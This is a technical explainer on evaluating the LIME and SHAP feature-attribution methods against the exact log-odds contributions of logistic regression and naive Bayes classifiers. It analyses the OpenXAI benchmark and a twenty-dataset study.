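# How well LIME and SHAP recover the true feature effects of logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on tabular data

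## How the classifiers and the explainers assign credit to features

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes one case, such as a loan applicant with a certain age, income and debt, and gives each of those inputs (the *features*) a score for its part in the model's output. Both calculate the scores by running the model on altered copies of the case, so they don't need access to its internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the players who earned it.

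Anyone with a fitted logistic regression or naive Bayes model can work out on paper what each feature added to a prediction. Those scores can serve as *ground truth* for testing LIME and SHAP (the *explainers*). The test runs an explainer on the classifier as though it were a black box, then compares the explainer's scores with the ground truth. For a large neural network, the correct scores aren't readily available, so it is hard to tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. The data in such tests are tables, with one *instance* per row and one feature per column, and in the basic case the classifier has to tell class 1 from class 0. The comparison is complicated by the fact that "what each feature added" has more than one reasonable meaning.

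### Log-odds that add up

A logistic regression has one *weight* w_j for each feature, plus an intercept w_0. For an instance with feature values x_1 to x_d it first computes the sum

s = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d

and then squeezes s into the range between 0 and 1:

P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Class 0 has the remaining probability, e^(−s) / (1 + e^(−s)). Dividing the probability of class 1 by that of class 0 cancels the denominators and leaves e^s. The logarithm of this ratio, the *log-odds*, is s. Feature j therefore adds exactly one term to the log-odds of an instance, w_j x_j, which is the feature's *raw contribution*.

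A feature's weight is the same for every instance, but its raw contribution can differ between instances. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* with an intercept of 0.69 and two features that each have a weight of 0.422. For the instance (1, 0), the log-odds are about 1.1, a probability of 0.75. The first feature contributes 0.422 and the second contributes nothing. An explainer that gave both features equal credit here would score perfectly against the weights but poorly against the raw contributions.

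Naive Bayes comes at the probability from the other side. It learns how common each class is (the prior) and how the values of each feature spread out within each class. Then it applies Bayes' theorem, on the "naive" assumption that the features are independent of one another within a class:

P(class c given x) = P(c) × P(x_1 given c) × … × P(x_d given c) / P(x)

The awkward term P(x) is the same for both classes, so it drops out of their ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

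log-odds = log (P(1) / P(0)) + Σ_j log (P(x_j given 1) / P(x_j given 0))

The log prior ratio plays the part of the intercept. Each feature then adds one log likelihood ratio, which is its raw contribution.

With a categorical feature the likelihoods are just frequencies. If 60% of the class 1 rows and 20% of the class 0 rows belong to homeowners, owning a home contributes log (0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.10, and not owning one contributes log (0.4 / 0.8), about −0.69. For a numerical feature the usual choice is Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the feature within each class. Writing out the two densities and taking the log of their ratio gives

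log (σ_0 / σ_1) + (x_j − μ_0)² / (2σ_0²) − (x_j − μ_1)² / (2σ_1²)

This is a parabola in x_j, so in general no single number can serve as the feature's weight. Suppose class 1 has mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. A value of 7 contributes about +1.3 towards class 1. A value of 10 contributes about −2.8 because it is much more likely under class 0's wider distribution, even though class 1 has the higher mean. The squares cancel only when the two standard deviations are equal, and the contribution is then a straight line with slope (μ_1 − μ_0) / σ² that crosses zero at the midpoint between the means.

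In the straight-line case, the Gaussian term is zero midway between the class means, while the logistic regression term is zero where the feature is zero. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues address the objection that infinitely many sets of scores add up to the same total by replying that their terms are the only decomposition the model uses to produce the log-odds. They are right about the shape of each term, but its zero point is a convention, because moving a constant from the term into the intercept doesn't change any prediction. One way to fix the zero point is to subtract each term's average over a sample of data, which gives *centred contributions*.

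### Why the probability does not split

Users mostly look at the probability, which, unlike the log-odds, is not a sum over features. The same change in one feature can therefore shift the probability by different amounts, depending on the values of the other features. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 when the log-odds would otherwise be 0. When the log-odds would otherwise be 3, the same feature raises the probability from 0.953 to 0.982, about an eighth as much. The same is true of naive Bayes, because its probability is the same S-shaped function of its own log-odds.

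Dividing the probability among features requires a rule for sharing out their joint effects, which the fitted weights do not supply. This affects both packages because they explain probabilities by default. Ribeiro and colleagues define the function to explain as the class probability, and LIME's documentation specifies that a classifier's prediction function should output probabilities. To avoid this problem, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues passed the explainers the log-odds function instead of the prediction function. A researcher who keeps the default and treats raw contributions as ground truth is comparing scores on two different scales.

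### Tabular LIME

LIME approximates the model f near one instance with a simpler model g. Ribeiro and colleagues choose g from a family of simple models by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g approximates f on sampled points, π gives more weight to points near the instance, and Ω penalises complexity. In practice g is a linear model, and its coefficients are the explanation.

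*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes each step of LIME's version for tabular data. This version first divides every numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set and records the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin. The linear model then uses a binary variable z_j in place of each feature's value. This variable is 1 if a row falls into the same bin as the instance being explained on feature j, and 0 otherwise.

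Next LIME generates new rows, 5,000 by default. For each numerical feature in a row, it picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. For each categorical feature, it draws a category at its training frequency and sets z_j to 1 if the category matches the instance's. Because LIME samples each feature separately, columns that are correlated in the training data are independent in the generated rows, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, so some rows may describe cases that could hardly exist. LIME then runs the model on each row to get its output.

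Not every row counts equally in the fit. If a row differs from the instance in k of the d features (meaning that k of its z's are 0), its weight is

exp (−k / (2ν²))

where ν is the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg print the default as √(0.75d), but the LIME documentation has 0.75√d, and so does the code, of which *lime tabular* is a copy. With the documented value the exponent becomes −k / (1.125d). A row that shares no bin at all with the instance then still has a weight of 0.41, against 1 for a row that shares them all, and this holds for any number of features. A typical row differs in three quarters of the features and has a weight of about 0.51. So the word "local" in LIME's name promises rather more than the default settings deliver on a table: the fit draws on the whole range of the data, with a mild preference for rows near the instance.

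Finally LIME fits the linear model by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It looks for the β that minimises

Σ_i weight_i × (f(row i) − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

with λ = 1. Against 5,000 rows so small a penalty hardly matters, and Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish the outcome from ordinary least squares at the default settings. (It does matter at much narrower kernel widths, where most weights are close to zero.) The coefficient β_j is then the score of feature j. It is roughly the model's average output when feature j lies in the instance's bin, minus the average output when it lies elsewhere; Garreau and von Luxburg also derive a closed form for it.

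When LIME bins numerical features, two instances that fall into the same bins on every feature get the same scores, apart from sampling noise, even though their raw contributions can differ. For example, if a logistic regression gives a feature the weight 2, the raw contributions in a bin from 1 to 3 run from 2 to 6. If users switch binning off, LIME draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution centred on its training mean (or, optionally, on the instance) and fits the linear model to the standardised values. The coefficients are then slopes, so they are closer to weights than to contributions.

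By default, LIME returns at most ten features per explanation. In a table with thirty columns, at least twenty get no score unless the user raises the limit.

### Shapley values and what a missing feature means

SHAP treats the features as players in a game. A *value function* v assigns to every subset S of features a number v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This is the model's actual output for the instance when S contains every feature, and an average output when S is empty. SHAP divides the difference between these two outputs among the features.

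Shapley's answer, from 1953, is to let the features arrive one at a time in random order, note how much v changes when feature j arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. Collecting the orders in which the same subset S comes before j gives the usual formula:

φ_j = Σ_S (s! (d − s − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all subsets S without j, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before j, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain in a survey of such methods. With two features it is ½ in both cases, so φ_1 is the plain average of what feature 1 adds on its own and what it adds after feature 2. The scores always sum to the instance's output minus v of the empty set.

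All of this leaves v unspecified. A model with five inputs cannot run on three, so the other two need substitute values. SHAP takes these from *background data*, a sample of rows, and averages the model's output over them. The scores can depend heavily on which sample is used. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x_1 × x_2 at the instance (1, 1). If the only background row is (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the product at 0, so each gets a credit of ½. If the row is (1, 0), x_1 already has the same value as in the instance, so x_2 gets the full credit of 1.

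There is a second choice, about how to draw the absent features:

- A *marginal* value function draws them independently of the known ones: v(S) is the average of f when the features in S keep the instance's values and the rest come from background rows.
- A *conditional* value function draws them from the distribution they have given the known ones: v(S) is the average of f over cases that share the instance's values on S.

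If an applicant's age of 22 is the only known feature, the marginal version of SHAP may fill in thirty years of work experience, while the conditional version will not. The two versions agree when the features are independent. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) observe in *shapr* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but proposed an estimation method that computes the marginal one. Most software still uses the marginal version.

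Marginal Shapley values are probably better than conditional ones for recovering what a particular classifier, such as a logistic regression, does with its inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with features the model uses, while marginal values gave it none. Chen and colleagues do not think either version is right for every purpose, and in a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, conditional values found more of the true ones.

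### KernelSHAP

The formula needs v for every subset of features. With d features there are 2^d subsets, which is about a thousand for ten features and about a million for twenty. KernelSHAP, the variant of SHAP that works with any model, replaces the sum with a regression that can use just a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee present it as linear LIME with different weights.

For each subset S of the features, Kernel SHAP builds one altered row per background row, keeping the instance's values for the features in S and taking the others from the background row. It runs the model on these rows and averages the outputs to get v(S). By default it evaluates 2d + 2048 subsets, where d is the number of features, according to the SHAP documentation. With twenty features and a hundred background rows, this comes to about 209,000 altered rows to explain one prediction, which is why the documentation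 recommends summarising a large background sample first.

Each subset then gets a weight from the *Shapley kernel*:

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

Here C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With four features, a subset of one or three has weight 0.25 and a subset of two has 0.125. Subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight because they isolate the effect of a single feature. In LIME, by contrast, a row's weight falls steadily as more of its features differ from the instance. The SHAP kernel is infinite for the empty and full subsets, which in practice imposes two hard constraints: the intercept must equal v of the empty set, and the intercept plus all the scores must equal the model's output for the instance.

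Under these constraints KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the values v(S), using a binary variable for whether each feature is in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this kernel, and with all subsets in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The default budget covers every subset for up to eleven features, so on tables that narrow the estimates depend on the background data but have no error from sampling subsets. Wider tables need sampling. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) describe a version that draws subsets in proportion to the kernel and then weights each draw equally. They repeated the estimate 250 times for one prediction on census income data and found that nearly all the error came from random variation between runs rather than bias. More samples therefore reduce the error, and they cut the variation further by pairing each subset with its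 complement.

Two settings in the package can change the scores in ways that a results table doesn't show. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP keeps only ten features by default, much as LIME does, and on a wide table the rest get scores of zero. The other setting is the link function. With the default, "identity", the scores add up to whatever the user's function returns, normally a probability. The alternative, "logit", gives scores in log-odds units, but it averages probabilities over the background data before converting to log-odds, which differs from explaining the log-odds function itself. For example, two background rows with log-odds of 0 and 4 have average log-odds of 2, but their average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a plain sum, which explaining the log-odds function preserves and the logit link generally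 does not.

### Measuring agreement

The classifier and the explainer each produce a list of d scores. Four measures are commonly used to assess how similar the two lists are.

Spearman's correlation replaces the scores in each list with their ranks and correlates the ranks. If neither list has ties, it equals 1 − 6 Σ D_j² / (d(d² − 1)), where d is the number of features and D_j is the difference between the two ranks of feature j. Kendall's correlation counts the pairs of features that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Both correlations run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical order.

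Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance compare the scores themselves. The cosine is Σ a_j b_j divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, so it is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. The Euclidean distance, √(Σ (a_j − b_j)²), is zero only when the lists are identical, so it is above zero even if they differ only in their units.

These measures can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Take true scores of (3.0, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09), where one feature does nearly all the work:

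| Explanation | Spearman | Kendall | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.9, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.10 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 2.61 |

The explanation in the upper row is very good, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.2. It estimates the effect of the dominant feature to within a few percent and misorders three features that have little effect. The explanation in the lower row gives the dominant feature barely more importance than the next feature, yet both of its rank correlations are 1.

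Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer Spearman's correlation. They argue that people usually see explanations as a short ranked list, and that small differences that don't change the ranking should not count. They also want a mistake about a very important feature to be penalized more than a mistake about a modest one. Spearman's coefficient does not do this, because swapping the features in first and second place lowers it by as much as swapping those in third and fourth. They concede that the measure may work less well on datasets with many unimportant features, whose order is largely noise.

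Anyone comparing feature scores also has to decide whether to count their signs. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rank features by absolute value because explanations are usually displayed that way. An explainer that got every magnitude right and every sign wrong would score a perfect 1 on this ranking, but its cosine similarity to the true scores would be −1.

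## Using the weights of a logistic regression as ground truth: the OpenXAI benchmark

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues already tested it on sparse logistic regressions trained to tell positive from negative product reviews. Each classifier used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. The test measured only recall, so an explanation with all the right words in the wrong order and with the wrong signs would have scored 100%.

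*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) also compares order and signs, but on tabular data. It is an open-source benchmark that packages datasets, trained models, explainers and measures of explanation quality. For its logistic regressions, the ground truth is the list of weights, w_1 to w_d.

### Datasets and models

Seven of the eight datasets are real. Four concern money: German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), HELOC (9,871 applications for a home equity line of credit), Give Me Some Credit (102,209 borrowers) and Adult Income (45,222 people). COMPAS has records of 6,172 criminal defendants, and the other two are medical, Pima Indians Diabetes (768 rows) and the Framingham Heart Study (3,658). These datasets have from 7 features (COMPAS) to 23 (HELOC), although German Credit's 20 features become 60 columns once each category has its own column. Agarwal and colleagues rescale the columns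 to between 0 and 1, then train a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset. The logistic regressions classify between 64% (German Credit) and 94% (Give Me Some Credit) of the test rows correctly. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because the explanations are compared with the model's weights, not with the real outcomes.

The eighth dataset is synthetic, with 20 independent features and ten clusters of rows, each with its own rule for assigning labels. Agarwal and colleagues designed it to avoid a trap in earlier synthetic benchmarks. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model can be accurate while relying on C and D, and an explainer that reports this is right about the model, yet it fails if the ground truth comes from the recipe for the data. Weights taken from the fitted model avoid the trap altogether. They are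 also the only sensible ground truth for the logistic regression on this dataset, since a single set of weights cannot reproduce ten different rules. (It gets 82% of the test rows right, against 90% for the neural network.)

### The agreement measures

Four of the measures look at the top k features in each list, where k is a number the tester chooses:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k that the two lists have in common.
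- *Rank agreement* counts a common feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- *Sign agreement* counts a common feature only if its score has the same sign in both.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two metrics use all the features. They are Spearman's rank correlation and *pairwise rank agreement*, which is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order.

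Suppose the weights are (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and the explanation is (2.5, 1.5, 0.4, 0.9), with features ranked by absolute value. For k = 3, the top features are 1, 2 and 3 in the weights and 1, 2 and 4 in the explanation. Features 1 and 2 are in both sets and have the same ranks, so feature agreement and rank agreement are both 2/3. Feature 2 has the wrong sign in the explanation, so sign agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3. Five of the six feature pairs are in the right order, and Spearman's correlation is 0.8.

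Agarwal and colleagues write that they average the top-k measures over every possible k, but most of their tables don't fit that description. With 20 features, random attributions should match k/20 of the top k features, which averages 0.525 over all values of k. The random baseline for the synthetic data is instead 0.155, close to the 0.15 expected from averaging over k = 1 to 5. The baselines for five of the real datasets fit the same pattern, so these averages probably cover only the top quarter of the features.

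The tables for HELOC and Adult Income look older. Their random baselines are close to 0.5, and their highest scores are 0.957 on HELOC and 0.923 on Adult Income. These are 22/23 and 12/13, the scores a perfect explanation would get if the area under a curve from k = 1 to k = d were divided by d instead of d − 1. A feature agreement of 0.957 on HELOC is therefore the maximum possible score.

### The scores

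Here are the results for the six datasets with the newer scoring:

| Dataset | LIME: rank correlation | KernelSHAP: rank correlation | LIME: feature agreement | KernelSHAP: feature agreement | Random: feature agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.822 | 0.544 | 0.155 |
| German Credit | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.971 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| COMPAS | 0.981 | 0.287 | 0.999 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
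| Give Me Some Credit | 0.920 | −0.053 | 0.954 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 0.986 | −0.047 | 0.985 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 0.991 | 0.208 | 0.971 | 0.475 | 0.168 |

Three gradient-based methods score 1.000 on all six agreement measures for all six datasets. On HELOC and Adult Income, the rank correlations are 0.994 and 0.921 for LIME, and 0.384 and 0.379 for KernelSHAP. LIME's weakest result is a rank agreement of 0.433 on the synthetic data, where it finds most of the leading features but often ranks them slightly too high or too low.

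The OpenXAI results for LIME and KernelSHAP depend more on the choice of ground truth and the settings than on the quality of the two methods. LIME appears nearly perfect, while KernelSHAP appears close to useless and does worse than random scores on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

### Why gradient methods get full marks

A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases. For the log-odds of a logistic regression, the rate of change with respect to x_j is w_j, so the gradient is the ground truth itself. For the probability P it is

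∂P/∂x_j = P(1 − P) × w_j

The factor P(1 − P) is positive and the same for every feature of an instance, so it rescales the whole list without changing any rank or sign. It therefore doesn't affect the six agreement measures, which depend only on ranks and signs.

The three methods with perfect scores are variations on this calculation. Vanilla Gradients takes the gradient at the instance, SmoothGrad averages the gradients at 500 noisy copies of it, and Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference point to the instance. An average of positive multiples of w is also a positive multiple of w, so all three methods always order the features correctly, and their perfect scores confirm only that the software works.

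Integrated Gradients normally ends by multiplying each averaged gradient by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value, but OpenXAI's settings turn this step off. With the step on and a reference point of zero, the method would rank features by w_j x_j. Its rank correlation on the Pima data would then drop from 1.000 to about −0.05, the score of another method that ranks features this way.

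In the older tables, Vanilla Gradients and Integrated Gradients have a sign agreement of only 0.469 on HELOC and 0.138 on Adult Income, even though their ranks are perfect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LIME beats other methods on sign agreement by 61.6% on average. A likely cause of the low scores is that the code explained whichever class the model predicted. The gradient for class 0 is −P(1 − P) × w_j, so every sign would be right for rows predicted as class 1 and wrong for the rest. The scores fit this explanation. On HELOC, where the two classes are about equally common, 0.469 is 49% of the maximum score, and on Adult Income, where high earners are a minority, 0.138 is 15% of the maximum. In the newer tables, the gradient methods get every sign right and LIME no longer has an advantage.

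LIME does well in OpenXAI because the benchmark's settings make it estimate a gradient. OpenXAI turns binning off and draws 1,000 rows close to the instance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on columns that run from 0 to 1. The S-shaped probability curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so the coefficients of LIME's linear fit are close to the curve's slopes. Agarwal and colleagues describe these settings as defaults, but the LIME package bins columns and samples more widely by default, so their scores are weak evidence of how well LIME performs with the package's own settings.

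### What KernelSHAP was estimating

OpenXAI runs KernelSHAP through Captum, a library of explanation methods. Captum's *KernelShap* replaces absent features with zero unless the user supplies other values, according to its documentation, and Agarwal and colleagues list no such values in their settings. The background data would then be a single row of zeros. Against that background, the Shapley value of feature j for the log-odds is exactly w_j x_j, the raw contribution. For the probability, it is a distorted version of w_j x_j.

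The signs of KernelSHAP's scores support this account. All features lie between 0 and 1, so w_j x_j can never have the opposite sign to w_j. If the background were an ordinary sample of rows, a below-average value would reverse the sign of the score. On all six datasets, KernelSHAP's sign agreement is within 0.001 of its feature agreement, so when it finds a leading feature, it nearly always gets the sign right too.

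A fourth gradient method, Gradient × Input, multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, which gives P(1 − P) × w_j x_j. This puts the features in exactly the order of their raw contributions, with no estimation error. Its rank correlation with the weights is 0.895 on the synthetic data, 0.320 on COMPAS and −0.047 on Pima. KernelSHAP's correlations are 0.868, 0.287 and −0.047, and its feature agreement is within 0.02 of Gradient × Input's on all six datasets. An explainer that recovered every raw contribution perfectly would therefore score about as poorly on this benchmark as KernelSHAP does.

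The paper's newer tables are a better source for these numbers than OpenXAI's public leaderboards, which have the older scores. At least one leaderboard row also looks like a copying error, because Gradient × Input has the same eight faithfulness scores, to three decimals, on German Credit as on the synthetic data. Its rank correlation on German Credit is 0.890 on the leaderboard and 0.122 in the newer table.

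### Sensitivity and contribution

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, who use raw contributions as ground truth, object to using weights. Weights are a *global* explanation, one list that summarises the model for the entire dataset, whereas LIME and SHAP give *local* explanations, which are supposed to depend on the instance. If the ground truth is the same for every instance, an explainer scores lower for reporting real differences between instances.

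In a model of loan default, the number of missed payments might have the largest weight. For an applicant who has never missed a payment, this feature adds nothing to the log-odds, so an explainer that gives it a score of zero describes her case correctly. The benchmark counts that zero as an error because the feature has the largest weight in the model.

The objection is right about contributions, but a weight correctly measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the feature changed. Because the model is linear in the log-odds, one more missed payment would raise every applicant's log-odds of default by the same amount. It is therefore correct to use a single list of weights for every instance if the explainer is meant to find sensitivities. An applicant needs the sensitivities to decide what to change before reapplying, and the contributions to understand why the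 model scored her as it did.

OpenXAI also measures sensitivity directly. Agarwal and colleagues add a little random noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and record the average change in the predicted probability. On COMPAS, the change is 0.058 for the features picked by LIME or the three gradient methods with perfect scores, 0.033 for those picked by KernelSHAP or Gradient × Input, and 0.029 for a random choice. The weights do identify the features that change the output most when perturbed, but this is hardly independent evidence, because adding equal noise to every numerical feature favours the features with the largest weights.

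Sensitivity and contribution have the same sign in a logistic regression with features between 0 and 1, but they can have opposite signs in naive Bayes. In the earlier Gaussian example (class 1 has mean 6 and standard deviation 1, class 0 has 4 and 2), a value of 7 contributes +1.3 to the log-odds of class 1, but the slope at that point is (7 − 4)/4 − (7 − 6)/1 = −0.25, so raising the value further makes class 1 less likely. OpenXAI doesn't include naive Bayes, which generally has no fixed weights to serve as ground truth.

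Weights have two weaknesses even as a measure of sensitivity. First, they depend on units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its weight by a thousand but leaves its raw contribution unchanged. Rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1 removes this dependence, but each weight then measures the effect of moving from the lowest value in the data to the highest. A few very large incomes can make that range much wider than any change a typical borrower could make. Second, changing a category changes two columns at once. When "owns a home" goes from 0 to 1, "rents" or another column goes from 1 to 0, so the effect of the change is the difference between two weights. This matters most for German Credit, where one-hot coding triples the number of columns.

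Some recent work uses contributions as the reference instead. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to 39,239 consumer loans with 24 features. They ranked each loan's features by weight times value, after adding up the columns that belong to the same category. They tested language models, not LIME or SHAP, on 500 loans. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all copied the reference ranking without error when the prompt included it. When the models had to work out the four most important features from the loan data and the predicted probability, they found 20%, 6% and 7% of them, respectively, compared with an average of 17% for picking four features at random. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the figures to 52%, 42% and 18%.

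The two results below chance may be due to the reference as much as to the language models. Weight times value measures each feature from zero, so a feature with a similar large value for every borrower can rank near the top without distinguishing borrowers. Geng and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, XGBoost, and used its SHAP values, which measure from a baseline prediction, as the reference. Without worked examples, all three language models came closer to this ranking than to the logistic regression ranking, with 21%, 23% and 10%. Geng and colleagues suggest that because XGBoost predicts better, its top features may be closer to general ideas about credit risk. Measuring from a baseline instead of zero is another possible reason, and their experiment cannot separate the two.

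## The first log-odds test: twenty datasets, two classifiers, three explainers

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues replaced OpenXAI's single list of weights with separate true scores for each instance, which are the raw contributions of its features. They used these scores to evaluate LIME, KernelSHAP and a third, simpler explainer on twenty public datasets.

An example in their appendix shows how this ground truth differs from the log-odds' sensitivity to each feature in naive Bayes. They fit the Gaussian version to six rows, three per class, with two features. At the instance (−2, −1), each feature adds about 12 to the log-odds of class 0, so the true scores are equal. Yet a one-unit change shifts the log-odds by 6 for the first feature and by 12 for the second. The scores are equal because the first feature's value is twice as far from the midpoint between the class means.

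### How the test works

The twenty datasets cover subjects such as income, insurance, heart disease, forged banknotes and spam. They range from 3 features (Haberman) to 58 (Spambase), according to the journal version of the study, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023). Six have no categorical features. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical columns (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and gave each category its own 0/1 column. They tuned the logistic regressions over 100 trials with L1 and L2 penalties, which shrink the weights.

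LIME and KernelSHAP each used 5,000 samples per explanation. All three explainers worked on the log-odds function. For each test instance, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues ranked the features by each explainer's absolute scores, calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the ranking by absolute raw contribution, and averaged the correlations over the test set.

The third explainer is local permutation importance (LPI). It replaces one feature's value with the value from another row, records the change in the model's output, and averages that change over N rows:

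LPI_j = (1/N) Σ_k (f(x with x_j taken from row k) − f(x))

The idea comes from *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* by Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), but they measured the change in the model's *loss*, meaning its error against the true label. If a feature pushes the model towards a wrong prediction, replacing its value can reduce the loss, so the feature's importance can be negative. Raw contributions don't depend on the label, so Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used the log-odds instead of the loss. In Casalicchio and colleagues' terms, the result measures feature *effect* rather than feature importance.

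### The averages, and why LPI came first

On logistic regression, the average rank correlation was 0.55 for LPI, 0.497 for LIME and 0.396 for SHAP. The order was the same on naive Bayes, with averages of 0.629, 0.552 and 0.401. These scores are mediocre, since an earlier version of the paper treated correlations above 0.7 as significant and none reaches that level.

The winner depends on the measure of agreement. LIME comes first for both classifiers on cosine similarity and on Euclidean similarity, though on one of the two its lead over LPI is at most 0.004. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures belong to which of these two measures, so only the order is safe to quote.)

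Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues call it a major open question why LPI so often beats LIME and SHAP when it doesn't try to split the prediction into additive terms. LPI's formula suggests why. When a function is a sum of one term per feature, replacing x_j changes only the term for feature j. LPI_j is therefore the average of that term over the data minus its value for the instance, which is the centred contribution with its sign reversed. The test ranks absolute scores, so the reversed sign doesn't matter.

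An exact marginal SHAP value calculated from the same rows equals the centred contribution, so LPI and SHAP should have ranked the features identically. On naive Bayes, their averages match to three decimals on three of the datasets (Attrition, Loan and Thera), but on Adult, SHAP averages about 0.40 and LPI about 0.75. The most likely cause of this gap is the way the two explainers were set up.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues don't state which background data they gave KernelSHAP. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests a single reference value or a short summary of the data, whereas LPI averages over a set of rows. The choice can make a big difference on naive Bayes, where a feature's contribution is a nonlinear function of its value, so the contribution at the feature's average value is not the same as its average contribution.

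Feature selection may also have contributed. Before version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP by default dropped features using AIC, a statistical criterion that penalises extra terms, whenever it had sampled less than a fifth of all possible subsets. With 5,000 samples, that happens on any table with 15 or more columns, which probably includes most of the twenty datasets once each category has its own column.

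### Datasets and classifiers

The results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. The earlier version of the paper ranked the three explainers on each dataset by their median correlation. On logistic regression, LIME came first on seven datasets, SHAP and LPI came first on six each, and SHAP and LPI tied on the last. On naive Bayes, LPI came first on fourteen datasets, LIME came first on four, and LPI and LIME tied on the other two, so SHAP never came first.

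The table shows average correlations for seven of the datasets from a run with *robust scaling*, which subtracts each column's median and divides by the distance between its first and third quartiles.

| Dataset | LIME: logistic regression | LIME: naive Bayes | SHAP: logistic regression | SHAP: naive Bayes | LPI: logistic regression | LPI: naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.075 | 0.706 | 0.372 | 0.396 | −0.104 | 0.750 |
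| Banknote | 0.798 | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.902 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.977 | 0.683 | 0.756 | 0.454 |
| Donors | 0.034 | 0.131 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.278 | 0.559 |
| Haberman | 0.364 | 0.844 | 0.961 | 0.032 | 0.292 | 0.870 |
| Insurance | 0.522 | 0.590 | −0.153 | 0.199 | 0.519 | 0.642 |
| Spambase | 0.142 | 0.794 | 0.967 | 0.194 | 0.024 | 0.473 |

An explainer that scores well on one classifier can score poorly on the other, even on the same data. On Spambase, SHAP puts the logistic regression's features in almost exactly the right order, but its correlation on naive Bayes is only 0.194. LIME does better on naive Bayes, with a correlation of 0.794, than on logistic regression, where it gets 0.142.

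Categorical features account for much of the variation on logistic regression. In this run, SHAP averages 0.93 on the six datasets without categorical features and 0.49 on the other fourteen. One reason is probably the way the ground truth treats one-hot columns. A homeowner has a 0 in the "rents" column, so that column's raw contribution is zero, whatever its weight. SHAP and LPI compare her with the other people in the data, some of whom rent, so they give the column a score for her not renting.

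With logistic regression, each instance of Adult has at most 14 non-zero contributions, one for each of its 6 numerical and 8 categorical features. All the other columns tie at zero, so an explainer that gives them small, unequal scores, in any order, lowers its correlation with the true contributions. Gaussian naive Bayes doesn't produce these ties, because a 0 in a column is generally more likely under one class than the other and so makes a contribution too. This may be why LIME and LPI do so much better on Adult with naive Bayes.

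A few of the datasets may be too easy. Both classifiers label every test row correctly on Attrition, Iris, Loan and Thera. Perfect accuracy is plausible for Iris, a table of flower measurements, but for Attrition, where the task is to predict which employees will leave their company, it suggests that some column reveals the label. The ground truth is still valid, but if one column accounts for nearly all of the prediction, Spearman's correlation depends mostly on the order of the other columns' tiny contributions.

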